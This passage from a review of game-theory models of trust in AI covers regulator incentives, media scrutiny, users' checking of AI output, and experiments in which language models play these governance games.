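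Other claims concern how people behave. O'Neill observed that reported mistrust and openness grew in the same years, but many other things changed in those years, and she doubts that polls measure trust well. Nguyen's claim that public scrutiny makes experts choose easily defended options is plausible, but testing it would require comparing expert decisions with and without that scrutiny. Researchers have already run experiments on the dispute between Gilbert and Sperber, though with single sentences rather than an hour's conversation with a machine. Experiments on AI explanations can test whether reasons help people reject wrong answers or just make them accept more answers, right or wrong.

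## Models in which users trust AI only when its regulators do their job

Users who can't judge an AI system may rely on its regulator, but regulators have costs and interests of their own, and how well they regulate may depend on how users respond. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled this dependence mathematically in *Trust AI Regulation?*. They concluded that discerning users, who adopt AI only if its regulator has a good record, can give regulators a reason to enforce safety rules, which gives companies a reason to follow them.

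The model uses evolutionary game theory. A game assigns a payoff to every combination of the players' actions, and the players need not be rational or well informed. They occasionally compare themselves with someone else in the same role and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Actions with higher payoffs therefore spread, and the researcher studies whether the population settles and, if so, where.

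For a very large population, the usual description of this copying is the replicator equation. If x is the fraction of users who trust AI, then:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff from trusting − payoff from not trusting)

The payoff difference determines whether trust grows or shrinks. The factor x(1 − x) is zero when all users do the same thing, because there is nobody different to copy. A population in which nobody trusts AI therefore stays that way until a few users try trusting it. Such a state is stable if the users who try something different do worse than everyone else, because they then switch back.

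### The players and their payoffs

The model has three populations: users, the companies that create AI systems ("creators"), and regulators. In each round, one user, one creator and one regulator interact. The user adopts the system or refuses it, the creator follows the safety rules or breaks them, and the regulator enforces the rules or doesn't. Alalawi and colleagues note that governments may delegate enforcement to private audit firms, which could raise their profits by doing less work.

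| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| b_U | User's benefit from safe AI | 4 |
| ε | Share of that benefit left if the AI is unsafe (negative if it does harm) | varies |
| b_P | Creator's income when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_P | Creator's cost of complying | 0.5 |
| u | Penalty for an unsafe creator | 1.5 |
| b_R | Regulator's funding when a user adopts | 4 |
| c_R | Regulator's cost of enforcing | 0.5 or 5 |
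| v | Regulator's cost of punishing an unsafe creator | 0.5 |

These quantities give the payoffs for the eight possible encounters.

| User | Creator | Regulator | User gets | Creator gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Adopts | Complies | Doesn't | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Adopts | Cuts corners | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
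| Adopts | Cuts corners | Doesn't | εb_U | b_P | b_R |
| Refuses | Complies | Enforces | 0 | −c_P | −c_R |
| Refuses | Complies | Doesn't | 0 | −c_P | 0 |
| Refuses | Cuts corners | Enforces | 0 | 0 | −c_R |
| Refuses | Cuts corners | Doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two features of the table matter a great deal later. Regulators receive funding only when someone adopts the AI, as if a tax on AI sales funded them. And an unsafe creator who meets an enforcing regulator pays a penalty but still sells the product, so enforcement helps users only by changing what creators do.

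In this model, trusting an AI system just means adopting it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticises earlier models for treating trust as a single decision like this, and instead studies repeated encounters in which users who trust a system check it less.

### Why enforcement dies out

Let x be the fraction of users who adopt, y the fraction of creators who comply and z the fraction of regulators who enforce. Averaging over the encounters in the table shows how much each player gains, on average, by choosing the cooperative action:

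- A user gains b_U[y + ε(1 − y)] by adopting.
- A creator gains −c_P + uxz by complying.
- A regulator gains −c_R − x(1 − y)v by enforcing.

The regulator's gain from enforcing is always negative. Enforcing lowers its payoff by c_R whatever the others do, and by a further v if it meets an adopting user and an unsafe creator, which happens with probability x(1 − y). The funding b_R does not affect the gain because a regulator gets it whenever a user adopts, whether or not it enforces. Regulators who do nothing always have higher payoffs, so others copy them and z falls towards zero.

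Complying reduces a creator's payoff by 0.5 but avoids a penalty of 1.5, so creators gain from it only if xz, the chance of meeting both an adopting user and an enforcing regulator, is above one third. As enforcement disappears, xz falls towards zero and creators stop complying. A bigger penalty can delay this but can't prevent it, because regulators eventually stop imposing the penalty.

Users are then left with unsafe AI. If ε is 0.2, unsafe AI still gives them a payoff of 0.8, and all of them adopt it. If ε is −0.1, their payoff from using it is −0.4, and none of them adopt it. A government would want neither outcome, but in the model, populations that start out mixed always end in one of the two.

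The result depends heavily on the assumption that a lax regulator loses nothing. In *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a similar model without this assumption. Companies publish true or false information, and a government regulator decides whether to act. Regulating brings the regulator a benefit B, failing to regulate brings it a loss D, and it earns a further return when users adopt true information. If B and D together exceed the cost of regulating, regulators come to regulate whatever companies and users do. Adding such a loss to the baseline model of Alalawi and colleagues would restore enforcement there too. If enforcement costs are low, any loss above 1 would be enough, because c_R and v add up to at most 1.

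Which assumption is better depends on the regulator. Inaction could hurt a minister who might lose office after a scandal, but it may not hurt an audit firm that nobody watches. The version by Li and colleagues is rather generous, since the regulator suffers the same loss for inaction even when every company is publishing the truth. Still, the collapse in the baseline model results from how Alalawi and colleagues set up the regulator's payoffs, so it doesn't apply to regulators in general.

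### Paying regulators to catch unsafe creators

Alalawi and colleagues next let governments pay a reward, b_fo, to a regulator who catches an unsafe creator whose product a user has adopted. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes −c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v), which can be positive. In their numerical examples, b_fo − v is 1.5 and the enforcement cost c_R is 0.5, so if every user adopts, the regulator gains from enforcing whenever more than a third of creators are unsafe.

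This produces a cycle. When many creators cut corners, regulators can collect many rewards, so they start enforcing. Once more than a third of regulators enforce, creators do better by complying, so more of them do. Regulators then find few violations and stop enforcing, creators go back to cutting corners, and the cycle starts again. The cycle arises because regulators are rewarded for each violation they find, so they lose income when enforcement succeeds.

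Alalawi and colleagues describe the cycle as a stable limit cycle, meaning a single loop that the population approaches from various starting points. But if all users adopt, their equations give a family of closed loops, one inside another, and the size of the swings depends on where the population starts. The average shares of complying creators and enforcing regulators are the same on every loop. Because the share of complying creators returns to its starting value after each cycle, complying and not complying must give creators the same average payoff. This requires the average share of enforcing regulators to be c_P/u, or one third. By the same reasoning for regulators, the average share of complying creators is 1 − c_R/(b_fo − v), or two thirds.

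Under those two formulas, doubling the penalty on creators halves average enforcement, from one third to one sixth, and leaves average compliance at 67%. Doubling the regulators' net reward raises average compliance to 83%. In this model, then, a government that wants safer AI should focus on the regulators' incentives, because regulators enforce less as penalties on creators grow.

Alalawi and colleagues conclude that rewards can support some trust when AI is "not too risky", and the averages also show where that limit lies. When two thirds of creators comply, a user who always adopts gains on average if the harm from unsafe AI is less than twice the benefit from safe AI. If the harm is greater, a population loses its trust even if it starts with a lot of it.

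A population that begins with too little trust may never reach the cycle. If unsafe AI is harmful, the state in which nobody adopts, complies or enforces remains stable no matter how large the reward for regulators is, because they can collect it only when users adopt. A lone user who tries AI gets an unsafe product, a lone creator who complies has no customers, and a lone regulator who enforces has nobody to catch. In numerical runs of the equations, Alalawi and colleagues found that some starting points led to the cycle and others to a complete absence of trust.

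The preprint lists one further stable state for harmful AI, in which everyone adopts, every creator complies and no regulator enforces, but its own equations imply that this state is unstable. With no enforcement, a creator who cuts corners saves c_P and risks nothing, so others do the same and compliance collapses. (A state is stable only if every eigenvalue, the rate at which a small departure from the state grows, is negative, and here one eigenvalue is +c_P.) The two main conclusions, on rewards and on conditional trust, do not depend on this error, and the journal version, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2026), repeats both.

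### Users who look at the regulator's record

In the last version of the model, users can see whether a regulator has a good reputation. A user either trusts conditionally, adopting AI only if the regulator enforces, or refuses AI altogether. A regulator who doesn't enforce now meets no adopting users and gets no funding. Its gain from enforcing is:

−c_R + b_R x + (b_fo − v)x(1 − y)

The new term, b_R x, is the funding that a regulator keeps through its good reputation. Unlike the reward for catching unsafe creators, it does not disappear when every creator complies. If everyone trusts conditionally and every creator complies, the last term is zero and the regulator gains b_R − c_R by enforcing. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, that gain is 3.5. If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1.

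Full trust, full compliance and full enforcement are therefore stable together if a regulator would lose more funding through a bad reputation than it spends on enforcing, and if the penalty for creators exceeds the cost of complying. Regulators don't need a reward for catching creators who break the rules. This is the main result in favour of discerning users, and it follows directly from the payoffs.

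The mechanism also depends on how regulators are funded. A state agency with a fixed budget receives the same funding whether or not the public trusts it, so the b_R x term drops out of its payoff and conditional trust gives it no reason to act. The agency might still care about its reputation for other reasons, but those would need their own term. The mechanism best fits a market of several audit firms that lose business when their approval becomes worthless. In a country with a single regulator, there are also no other regulators for it to copy.

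Conditional trust does not remove the bad outcome either. If no regulator enforces, a conditional truster never adopts AI and earns zero, the same as a user who always refuses it, so refusers have no reason to change. If all creators are unsafe and there is no reward for catching them, a cheap regulator gains 3.5x − 0.5 by enforcing, where x is the share of users who trust conditionally. This is negative when x is below about 14%, so the first regulator to enforce loses money and the others don't follow. In a very large population, a state without trust can therefore persist, even where full trust would also be stable.

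Small populations behave differently because of chance. Alalawi and colleagues also studied populations of 100 users, 100 creators and 100 regulators in which copying is unreliable. A player who looks at someone earning 3.5 more has a 59% probability of copying them, against 50% for someone earning the same. In such a population, conditional trust can spread by luck when nobody enforces, because it doesn't lower users' payoffs. Once it passes the threshold, regulators earn more by enforcing, and the population can move towards enforcement. This explains why, when enforcement costs were low, they found that conditional trust led to safe, regulated and trusted AI at every level of reward, whether unsafe AI was mildly useful or harmful.

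### When conditional trust reduces adoption

When enforcement costs 5, regulators lose money by enforcing even if all users trust them and all creators comply, so the good state is no longer stable. If every creator is unsafe, regulators gain from enforcing only when the reward is above 1.5, and the populations then cycle much as described above. Alalawi and colleagues found that trust, enforcement and safety never emerged at this cost when unsafe AI was harmful.

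Conditional trust can leave users worse off than unconditional trust if unsafe AI is still somewhat useful. Users who trust unconditionally adopt unsafe AI and get a payoff of 0.8 when ε is 0.2. Users who trust conditionally refuse the AI when they see that the regulator isn't enforcing, and get nothing. Their refusal is meant to push the regulator to enforce, but it has no effect on a regulator that lacks the resources to enforce.

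It is debatable whether this counts against discernment. The 0.8 is what the user gets, and the model leaves out harm to anyone else, so a society might be better off if people avoid unsafe products. But in the model, users who trust only well-regulated systems do lose out when good regulation is out of reach. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should build up their own capacity to test AI and subsidise organisations that do it well, since evaluating the largest systems requires expensive hardware and scarce experts.

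Users in this version can choose only between conditional trust and refusal. If they could also trust unconditionally, discernment would be harder to sustain. Where all creators comply and all regulators enforce, conditional and unconditional trusters both earn 4, so nothing stops users from drifting into unconditional trust. A regulator that fails to enforce loses funding only from conditional users, and when enforcement is cheap, at least 12.5% of users must be conditional for enforcement to be worthwhile. The other users, up to 87.5%, are then protected without checking regulators' records.

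### If reputations are inaccurate or cost something to learn

Alalawi and colleagues assume that users learn a regulator's conduct accurately and at no cost. Accuracy is the less demanding of these two assumptions, at least when enforcement is cheap. Suppose that a regulator's reputation matches its conduct with probability q. If all users trust conditionally and all creators comply, a regulator that enforces keeps its funding with probability q, and one that doesn't keeps it with probability 1 − q. The gain from enforcing is then (2q − 1)b_R − c_R, where b_R is the funding and c_R is the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, a regulator gains from enforcing if reputations are right more than 56.25% of the time. The threshold rises to 75% if enforcement costs 2, and to about 94% if it costs 3.5.

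Even 56% may be hard to reach, because a regulator's results are ambiguous. A regulator that reports no violations may have deterred them all or may never have looked. Alalawi and colleagues suggest ways to make regulators' good work visible, such as a public register of the evaluations each AI model has undergone, and having regulators publish their planned tests so that outsiders can check whether they ran them.

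A bigger difficulty arises if learning a regulator's record lowers a user's payoff even slightly. Users whose trust depends on that record then do slightly worse than users who never trust AI when no regulator enforces the rules, and slightly worse than users who always trust it when every regulator does. The population becomes less likely to leave the no-trust state by chance, and the good state loses the conditional users who maintain it.

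Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled this problem with users and creators but no regulator. Users can always adopt AI, never adopt it, follow a media outlet that investigates creators, or follow one that gives random verdicts. The investigating outlet is usually right but charges a fee, while the random one is free.

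In one example, a user gains 0.4 from adopting safe AI and loses 0.8 from adopting unsafe AI, and the good outlet is right 90% of the time but following it takes 0.05 off the user's payoff. Following the good outlet is better than refusing AI once about 30% of creators are safe, but above about 88%, so few products are unsafe that a user does better by adopting everything. Creators comply only if more than 62.5% of users follow the good outlet. So users start following the outlet, creators respond by making safe AI, users stop following the outlet, and creators go back to making unsafe AI until the outlet is worth following again.

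The same payoffs can also lead to collapse. When half of the creators were safe at the start, the cycle continued indefinitely, but when 45% were, the population ended with no adoption and no safe AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues then tried 1,172,286 starting mixtures, using slightly different costs, and 38.6% of them collapsed. In their simulations, small populations recovered because players occasionally tried a new strategy at random. How bad a collapse is therefore depends on how willing people are to try a technology that everyone around them has rejected.

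### Journalists and commentators who need a reason to investigate

Somebody has to produce the information, and that person also has costs. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators to the three-population model as a fourth population. A commentator who investigates pays a cost c_I and is always right. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. When users follow the recommendations, a correct one earns the commentator a reputational benefit b_I and a wrong one costs c_w. The gain from investigating is therefore:

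(fraction of users who follow) × p_w × (b_I + c_w) − c_I

Commentators investigate only if enough people listen to them and mistakes are embarrassing enough. For example, suppose an uninformed recommendation is right half the time, everyone follows the commentators, and a mistake lowers a commentator's payoff by 1. If investigating lowers the payoff by 0.5, it is worthwhile for any positive benefit from a correct recommendation. If investigating lowers it by 5, that benefit must exceed 9. The formula also implies that commentators who guess well have less reason to investigate, because they are seldom caught making a mistake.

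Balabanova and colleagues compare two roles for commentators. In one, commentators investigate regulators, and the model again produces the conditional trust described above. The outcome in which AI is safe, regulated and trusted is stable if enforcement costs less than the funding it protects, the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, and commentators gain on balance from investigating. If their reports are no better than coin tosses, the regulator has no incentive to enforce the rules, because q in the accuracy calculation above is then one half and the regulator's gain is −c_R.

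In the other version, commentators investigate creators directly, and users adopt only the systems that commentators recommend. An unsafe creator loses its sales, which are worth 4, so it gains 3.5 by complying if everyone follows informed reports, compared with only 1 when the incentive was a regulator's penalty. Creators become safe without enforcement, so regulators have nobody to catch, and enforcement disappears harmlessly. This arrangement is stable even if enforcement would be very expensive, whereas the version based on regulators' reputations fails in that case.

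On these numbers, investigating companies looks better than investigating their regulators, but the comparison assumes that both investigations cost the same and are perfectly accurate. A newspaper can probably find out whether a regulator has carried out any inspections this year more easily than whether a large AI system is safe, which might require access to the system and a team of specialists. A fair comparison would need realistic costs for each investigation, and the model has no data on them.

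Even with media commentators, if unsafe AI is harmful, both versions have a stable state in which users ignore the commentators, commentators don't investigate, creators cut corners and regulators do nothing. A population that starts there tends to stay there. If unsafe AI is mildly useful, users keep following recommendations even when commentators are guessing. When commentators also gain little from being right and lose little from being wrong, factual reporting collapses and more creators build unsafe AI.

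Balabanova and colleagues conclude that transparency about AI systems is not enough, and that governments should also make developers and regulators easier to investigate. In the model, this would lower c_I, which determines whether anyone investigates. Disclosure would then be useful even if ordinary users didn't understand it, somewhat like O'Neill's proposal that institutions should answer to independent examiners. But the examiners in the model are honest only when it benefits them, and users can't check which of them have actually investigated.

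### Language models in the players' seats

Two of these projects also had language models play the games. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, acted as user, creator and regulator, with the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues. The experimenters varied the cost of enforcement, the reward for regulators and whether unsafe AI was mildly useful or harmful, and ran both one-round and ten-round games.

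In the most important case, when enforcement was cheap, conditional trust led GPT-4o's agents to adopt, comply and enforce, as the theory predicts. When enforcement was expensive, they were more trusting than the theory predicts. Conditional trust had the opposite effect on Mistral Large's agents. In single games without it, they tended to trust and cooperate even when enforcement was expensive, but with it they refused to adopt, cut corners and did not enforce. That agrees with the theory for expensive enforcement and contradicts it for cheap enforcement.

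GPT-4o played closer to the theoretical predictions for single games when the game was repeated. Its creators and regulators started out cooperative but became less so. Apart from an early dip, Mistral Large stayed mostly cooperative over ten rounds. When Buscemi and colleagues gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a risk-averse user or a strict regulator, the two models behaved more alike. The researchers tested personalities only with conditional trust, low enforcement costs and harmful AI. In most of these games nobody trusted, complied or enforced, although the theory predicts the opposite for small populations.

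Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test with a fourth agent as commentator. As the theory predicts, commentators investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough, users always adopted the AI, which was mildly useful in these games even when unsafe, and regulators did not enforce when commentators were investigating creators. When commentators investigated regulators instead, creators cut corners more often than the theory predicts.

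None of these results is evidence about how people behave. The experimenters put the payoffs into the instructions, so an agent that follows them shows that it can use a table of numbers, not that real regulators face those payoffs. The agents also chose their actions directly, whereas the theory is about populations that learn by copying. Since GPT-4o and Mistral Large responded to conditional trust in opposite ways, at least one of them must be a poor stand-in for the public. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the language models may have absorbed real attitudes to AI from their training data, but warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results.

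The wording could also affect the results. Balabanova and colleagues labelled the actions "Option A" and "Option B" to keep words like "trust" from influencing the agents. In the example they print, Option A is the cooperative choice for all four players, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look cooperative. This tendency can't explain all the results, as the regulators mostly chose Option B, but swapping the labels would be an easy way to test for it.

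The equations are more useful than the simulations for deciding what to measure. They imply that conditional trust works only if a regulator's income or standing falls when users lose confidence in it, if enforcement costs less than that loss, and if enough users act on what they learn about regulators. Researchers could examine the first two conditions in regulators' accounts. For the third, they would need evidence on whether real people's trust in AI depends on how well it is regulated.

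## Models in which trust means checking less often

Another group of models describes people who use an AI system every day and must repeatedly decide whether to check its output. In these models, trusting a system means checking it less often, and developers may behave better or worse depending on how many of their users check.

### When one person should check

Checking a single answer is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the check would avoid, exceeds the cost of checking. If one answer in twenty is wrong and a wrong answer would cost £100, a check that catches every error is worth up to £5 of the user's time.

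Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version of this rule. Their worker can do a task by hand, leave it to an AI, or leave it to the AI and check the result:

value of checking = (chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × net gain from correcting it) − cost of checking

The net gain from correcting an AI error is the amount at stake, multiplied by the chance that the worker's own answer is right, minus the effort of redoing the task. In the paper's example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. If the effort of redoing the task is valued at 2, correcting an error gains the worker 8.5 on average, so a check that catches half of the errors is worth up to 1.49. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same check is worth up to 0.21, so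 a rational user checks a better system less.

A small improvement in the AI can make a rational worker switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything, because the gain from delegating in the model is proportional to the share of work delegated. For example, consider a worker who is 75% accurate and can't spot the AI's errors at all, and for whom the effort of doing the task by hand is equivalent to a loss of 1.2. Delegating to an AI that is 65% accurate loses 1.4 on average, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7, so the worker delegates everything and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. This is rational for the worker, but the AI's improvement leaves the employer worse off, because the employer has more at stake and bears less of the effort.

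Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate these quantities with 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician's diagnoses fully matched the experts' in 17 cases without the AI and in 15 with it, while the AI alone matched in 14. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. The calculation implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician using it.

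### Trust as a way to save on checking

A person who uses the same system many times can learn from earlier checks. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as reduced monitoring. They take this idea from social scientists such as Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as a shortcut that saves people from working out every way an interaction could go wrong. The definition separates trust from cooperation. Many earlier game models measured trust by how cooperatively people acted, so researchers could not use them to test whether trust leads to cooperation.

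*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) had already applied this idea to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. A player using tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, which requires knowing what the partner did. Most models assume that getting this information takes no time or effort, but finding out whether a shopping assistant recommended the best product or the most profitable one takes time.

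Han and colleagues charged players for each check and added a strategy that learns to trust. It plays tit-for-tat, checking every round, until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the uncooperative ones by a set number. It then cooperates and checks only occasionally, returning to tit-for-tat if it catches the partner cheating. They also added a strategy that cooperates until it has earned trust and then cheats. The trusting strategy did best when the interaction lasted many rounds and the stakes were moderate.

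Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to games with less temptation to cheat. The trusting strategy was common in all of them, but it raised cooperation most where the temptation was strong. In games where the players mainly needed to coordinate, unconditional cooperators could do well without ever checking, so trust added little.

Trust was more useful when players sometimes chose the wrong action by accident. One such mistake can set off a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, but a player who isn't checking that round doesn't notice it and so doesn't retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when these mistakes happened 2–3% of the time. But when trusting players checked only 4% of later rounds instead of 25%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, though it rose in the two gentler games.

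This definition also lets researchers measure trust by counting how often people pay to check. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment in which investors could request information about how their partners had behaved. Investors requested less of it when it cost money, and less still in later rounds, much as players using the trusting strategy would.

### Developers who respond to checking

In those games both players have the same options, which is a poor description of a company and its customers. *Trust or Check?* gives them different ones. Developers make either safe AI or unsafe AI, and each user plays ten rounds with one developer. A user can follow any of five strategies:

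- Always adopt the AI and never check.
- Never adopt it.
- Check every round, and stop using the AI after finding that it is unsafe (tit-for-tat).
- Learn to trust: check every round until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then check with a probability of 25%.
- Learn to distrust: check every round until the developer has been unsafe three times in a row, then refuse the AI and check with a probability of 25%.

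A user gains 4 per round from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. A developer earns 4 whenever a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5, and it incurs a penalty of 0.1 for selling an unsafe one. If k is the cost of one check, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| User's strategy | User, with safe developer | User, with unsafe developer | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
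|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Learn to trust | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Learn to distrust | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With a safe developer, a user who learns to trust checks three times and then, on average, in a quarter of the remaining seven rounds. That makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds, or 0.475 per round. With an unsafe developer, all three kinds of checker use the product once, discover the problem and leave, so the developer earns a tenth of 3.9.

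An unsafe developer therefore earns 0.4 more than a safe one from a user who never checks, but 3.11 less from a user who checks. If all users start by adopting the AI, a developer earns more by being safe when the share of users who check exceeds 0.4 ÷ 3.51, or about 11%. The users who never check, up to about 89% of the total, are then protected too.

The threshold depends mostly on the cost of safety. If safety cost 2 instead of 0.5, developers would have to expect 54% of users to check. Extending the relationship from ten rounds to 100 only lowers the threshold to 10%. But if users dealt with a developer only twice, it would rise to about 21%, because an unsafe developer would keep half of its income from users who check.

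### Why checkers lose ground

Checkers benefit everyone, but they alone bear the burden of checking. When every developer is safe, a user who never checks gets 4, and one who has learned to trust gets 4 − 0.475k. Users copy whoever is doing better, so checking becomes rarer. This is free-riding, since each user would like somebody else to do the checking. The decline does not stop at 11%, because a single user's decision has almost no effect on what developers do.

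Once fewer than 11% of users check, developers gain by acting unsafely, which makes checking worthwhile again if it reduces a user's payoff by little enough. If checking reduces the payoff by 0.1, learning to trust does better than never checking when more than about 7% of developers are unsafe. If it reduces the payoff by 0.5, the threshold is 52%. Above a reduction of 0.72, learning to trust never does better, even if every developer is unsafe, because the checks reduce the payoff by more than the harm they prevent would.

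If the only users left are those who never check and those who learn to trust, the equations make the mix of users and the mix of developers cycle around a balance point. The share of users who check averages 11% over a full cycle, both when a check costs 0.1 and when it costs 0.5. But the share of safe developers averages 93% at the lower cost and only 48% at the higher one. In this model, a lower checking cost makes developers safer on average, even with no long-run increase in checking, because users begin checking again while unsafe products are still rare.

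*Trust or Check?* does not list such balance points as equilibria. It rejects the one with tit-for-tat users because the share of safe developers would exceed 100%, but its formula gives a share above 100% only when unsafe AI is useful. The balance point exists when unsafe AI is harmful and checks cost less than 0.72.

### Where the populations settle

The model has three simple outcomes that can be stable:

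- Nobody adopts the AI, and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI does net harm.
- Everyone adopts it, and it is unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI is still of some use and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone adopts it, and it is safe. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

With the numbers above, only the first outcome is stable, because the penalty (0.1) is below the safety cost (0.5) and unsafe AI is harmful.

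None of the three conditions includes the cost of checking. In the safe outcome nobody checks, and the penalty alone deters unsafe development. However, checking can determine which outcome the population reaches. If the penalty were 0.6, both the first and the third outcomes would be stable, and a population with many unsafe developers might need some checkers to move from one to the other.

In numerical runs with the original penalty, starting from equal numbers of every strategy, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. At a low cost, developers quickly became safe. The stability conditions imply that this can't be permanent, but it can last a long time because users are slow to give up checking when the cost is low. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Users who never checked were often the most common, developers exploited them, more vigilant users spread, and developers improved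 again. At a cost of 1, users also stopped checking and developers became unsafe, but users then abandoned the AI and did not return.

The payoffs explain the difference between the last two runs. At a cost of 0.5, learning to distrust is the best strategy when between 51% and 92% of developers are unsafe. Below that range, users do better by adopting blindly, and above it, by refusing. At a cost of 1, the range shrinks to 80–84%, so checking is very unlikely to recover as safety declines.

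This collapse is partly due to a questionable assumption that users who have caught an unsafe developer and left keep paying to check it, either in every round or, if they learn to distrust, in some rounds. Real customers would often leave without checking again. If users who learn to trust paid for only one check on an unsafe developer, then even at a cost of 1 they would do better than both blind adopters and refusers when between 43% and 95% of developers were unsafe. Checking might then recover at a cost where it collapses in the published run.

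*Trust or Check?* also studied populations of 100 users and 100 developers, where chance matters more. Adding the two strategies that learn raised adoption at every checking cost examined. Those strategies were the most common when a check cost less than about 0.2. When the penalty was large, most users adopted without checking.

### Learners who keep experimenting

The same game had different results when each simulated user and developer learned from its own experience instead of copying others. They used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each strategy's payoff and usually picks the strategy with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random, which is called exploration. Exploration made up 1% of all choices in the main runs.

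Developers remained mostly safe at a checking cost of 1, the level at which the copying population had collapsed. More users adopted blindly as the cost rose, but enough still used the learn-to-trust strategy to keep most developers safe. At a cost of 1.5, more developers became unsafe, and at 2, the checkers disappeared and adoption collapsed.

When exploration increased to 10%, 56% of developers were still safe even when checks cost 2. Three of the five strategies involve checking, so random exploration alone would make only 6% of users check at any time. That is about half the share needed, so some of the other users were presumably checking because it had worked well for them. Learners who changed their estimates quickly did worse, because they switched to blind adoption after a run of good results. With fast learning and only 0.1% exploration, every developer was unsafe once checks cost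 1.

Exploration maintains the habit of checking even when things are going well and checking looks wasteful. Newcomers and curious people might also maintain it among real users, though the simulation doesn't show how many such people there are.

### Whether a minority of checkers is enough

Economists proposed a similar idea for ordinary products in the 1970s. Under the "informed minority" hypothesis, sellers in a competitive market offer everyone fair terms if enough buyers compare terms and sellers can't tell which buyers do. In an example by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, a third of buyers was enough.

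Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, looked for this minority among 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it. Opening the licence was easy, so the main obstacle seems to have been reading and understanding it. In an earlier working paper (2009), they estimated that losing every informed buyer would cost a seller less than offering a single favourable term, such as maintenance and support.

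If only 0.2% of AI users checked, safety would pay in the model only if it cost the developer no more than the penalty plus about 0.2% of revenue. However, few buyers need the terms of a software licence, while an AI's mistakes can affect users the same day. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, so the few who checked did so where they had more reason for suspicion. The study also doesn't show that the terms were bad, because sellers may offer good terms to protect their reputations.

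The checkers might persist if some people check for reasons of their own. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that a lasting minority of users who want understanding or certainty could prevent a slide into universal delegation. The argument is conceptual and has no data, but it fits the developer game well. If 12% of users enjoyed checking enough to do it regardless of the effort, developers would do best to be safe and everyone else could free-ride on that checking indefinitely.

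Hila describes the general problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each person does better by delegating, whatever the others do. This isn't true in the game in *Trust or Check?* when checking is easy, because a user gains by checking once enough developers are unsafe. Checking can therefore recover after a decline, which would not happen in a true prisoner's dilemma played by self-interested people. Hila expects workplaces and other institutions to set rules on how people use AI, with rewards and punishments that would reduce free-riding but probably not end it.

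The recovery also depends on users responding to what developers do rather than to each other. In Biswas (2026), *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated users see how often their colleagues accept AI answers without checking, and each unchecked use they see makes doing the same more attractive. With this influence, harm from unchecked answers rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, on a measure that counts a wrong answer as 1 and a partly right one as a half. Sharing experience of how well the AI had worked did not have this effect, because it brought users' opinions closer together without increasing their overall reliance on the AI.

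Biswas found that making other people's checks visible reversed the decline, but making checks easier did not reduce users' losses. In the developer game, by contrast, easy checks allow vigilance to recover. The AI's quality is fixed in Biswas's model, so no developer can improve it when users check more. An employer choosing between the two remedies would need to know whether its staff skip checks because the checks take too long or because nobody else seems to do them.

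### Checks that miss things and developers who wait

*Trust or Check?* assumes that all users face the same costs and are equally likely to meet any developer. In reality, a pharmacist can check a dosage in seconds and most patients can't. A company could therefore make safe products for experts and carelessly made ones for everyone else, and the experts' checking would no longer protect other users.

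A check in the game always reveals the truth. Han and colleagues state the same assumption in a footnote, because a player who puts enough resources into checking can always find out what the partner did. If each check caught an unsafe developer half the time, and users checked every round and left for good after catching it, the threshold would rise only from 11% to 13%, because repeated checks would soon expose the developer. If each check succeeded one time in ten, the threshold would be 29%. Users might also take a run of checks that found nothing as proof of safety and check less while the developer remained unsafe.

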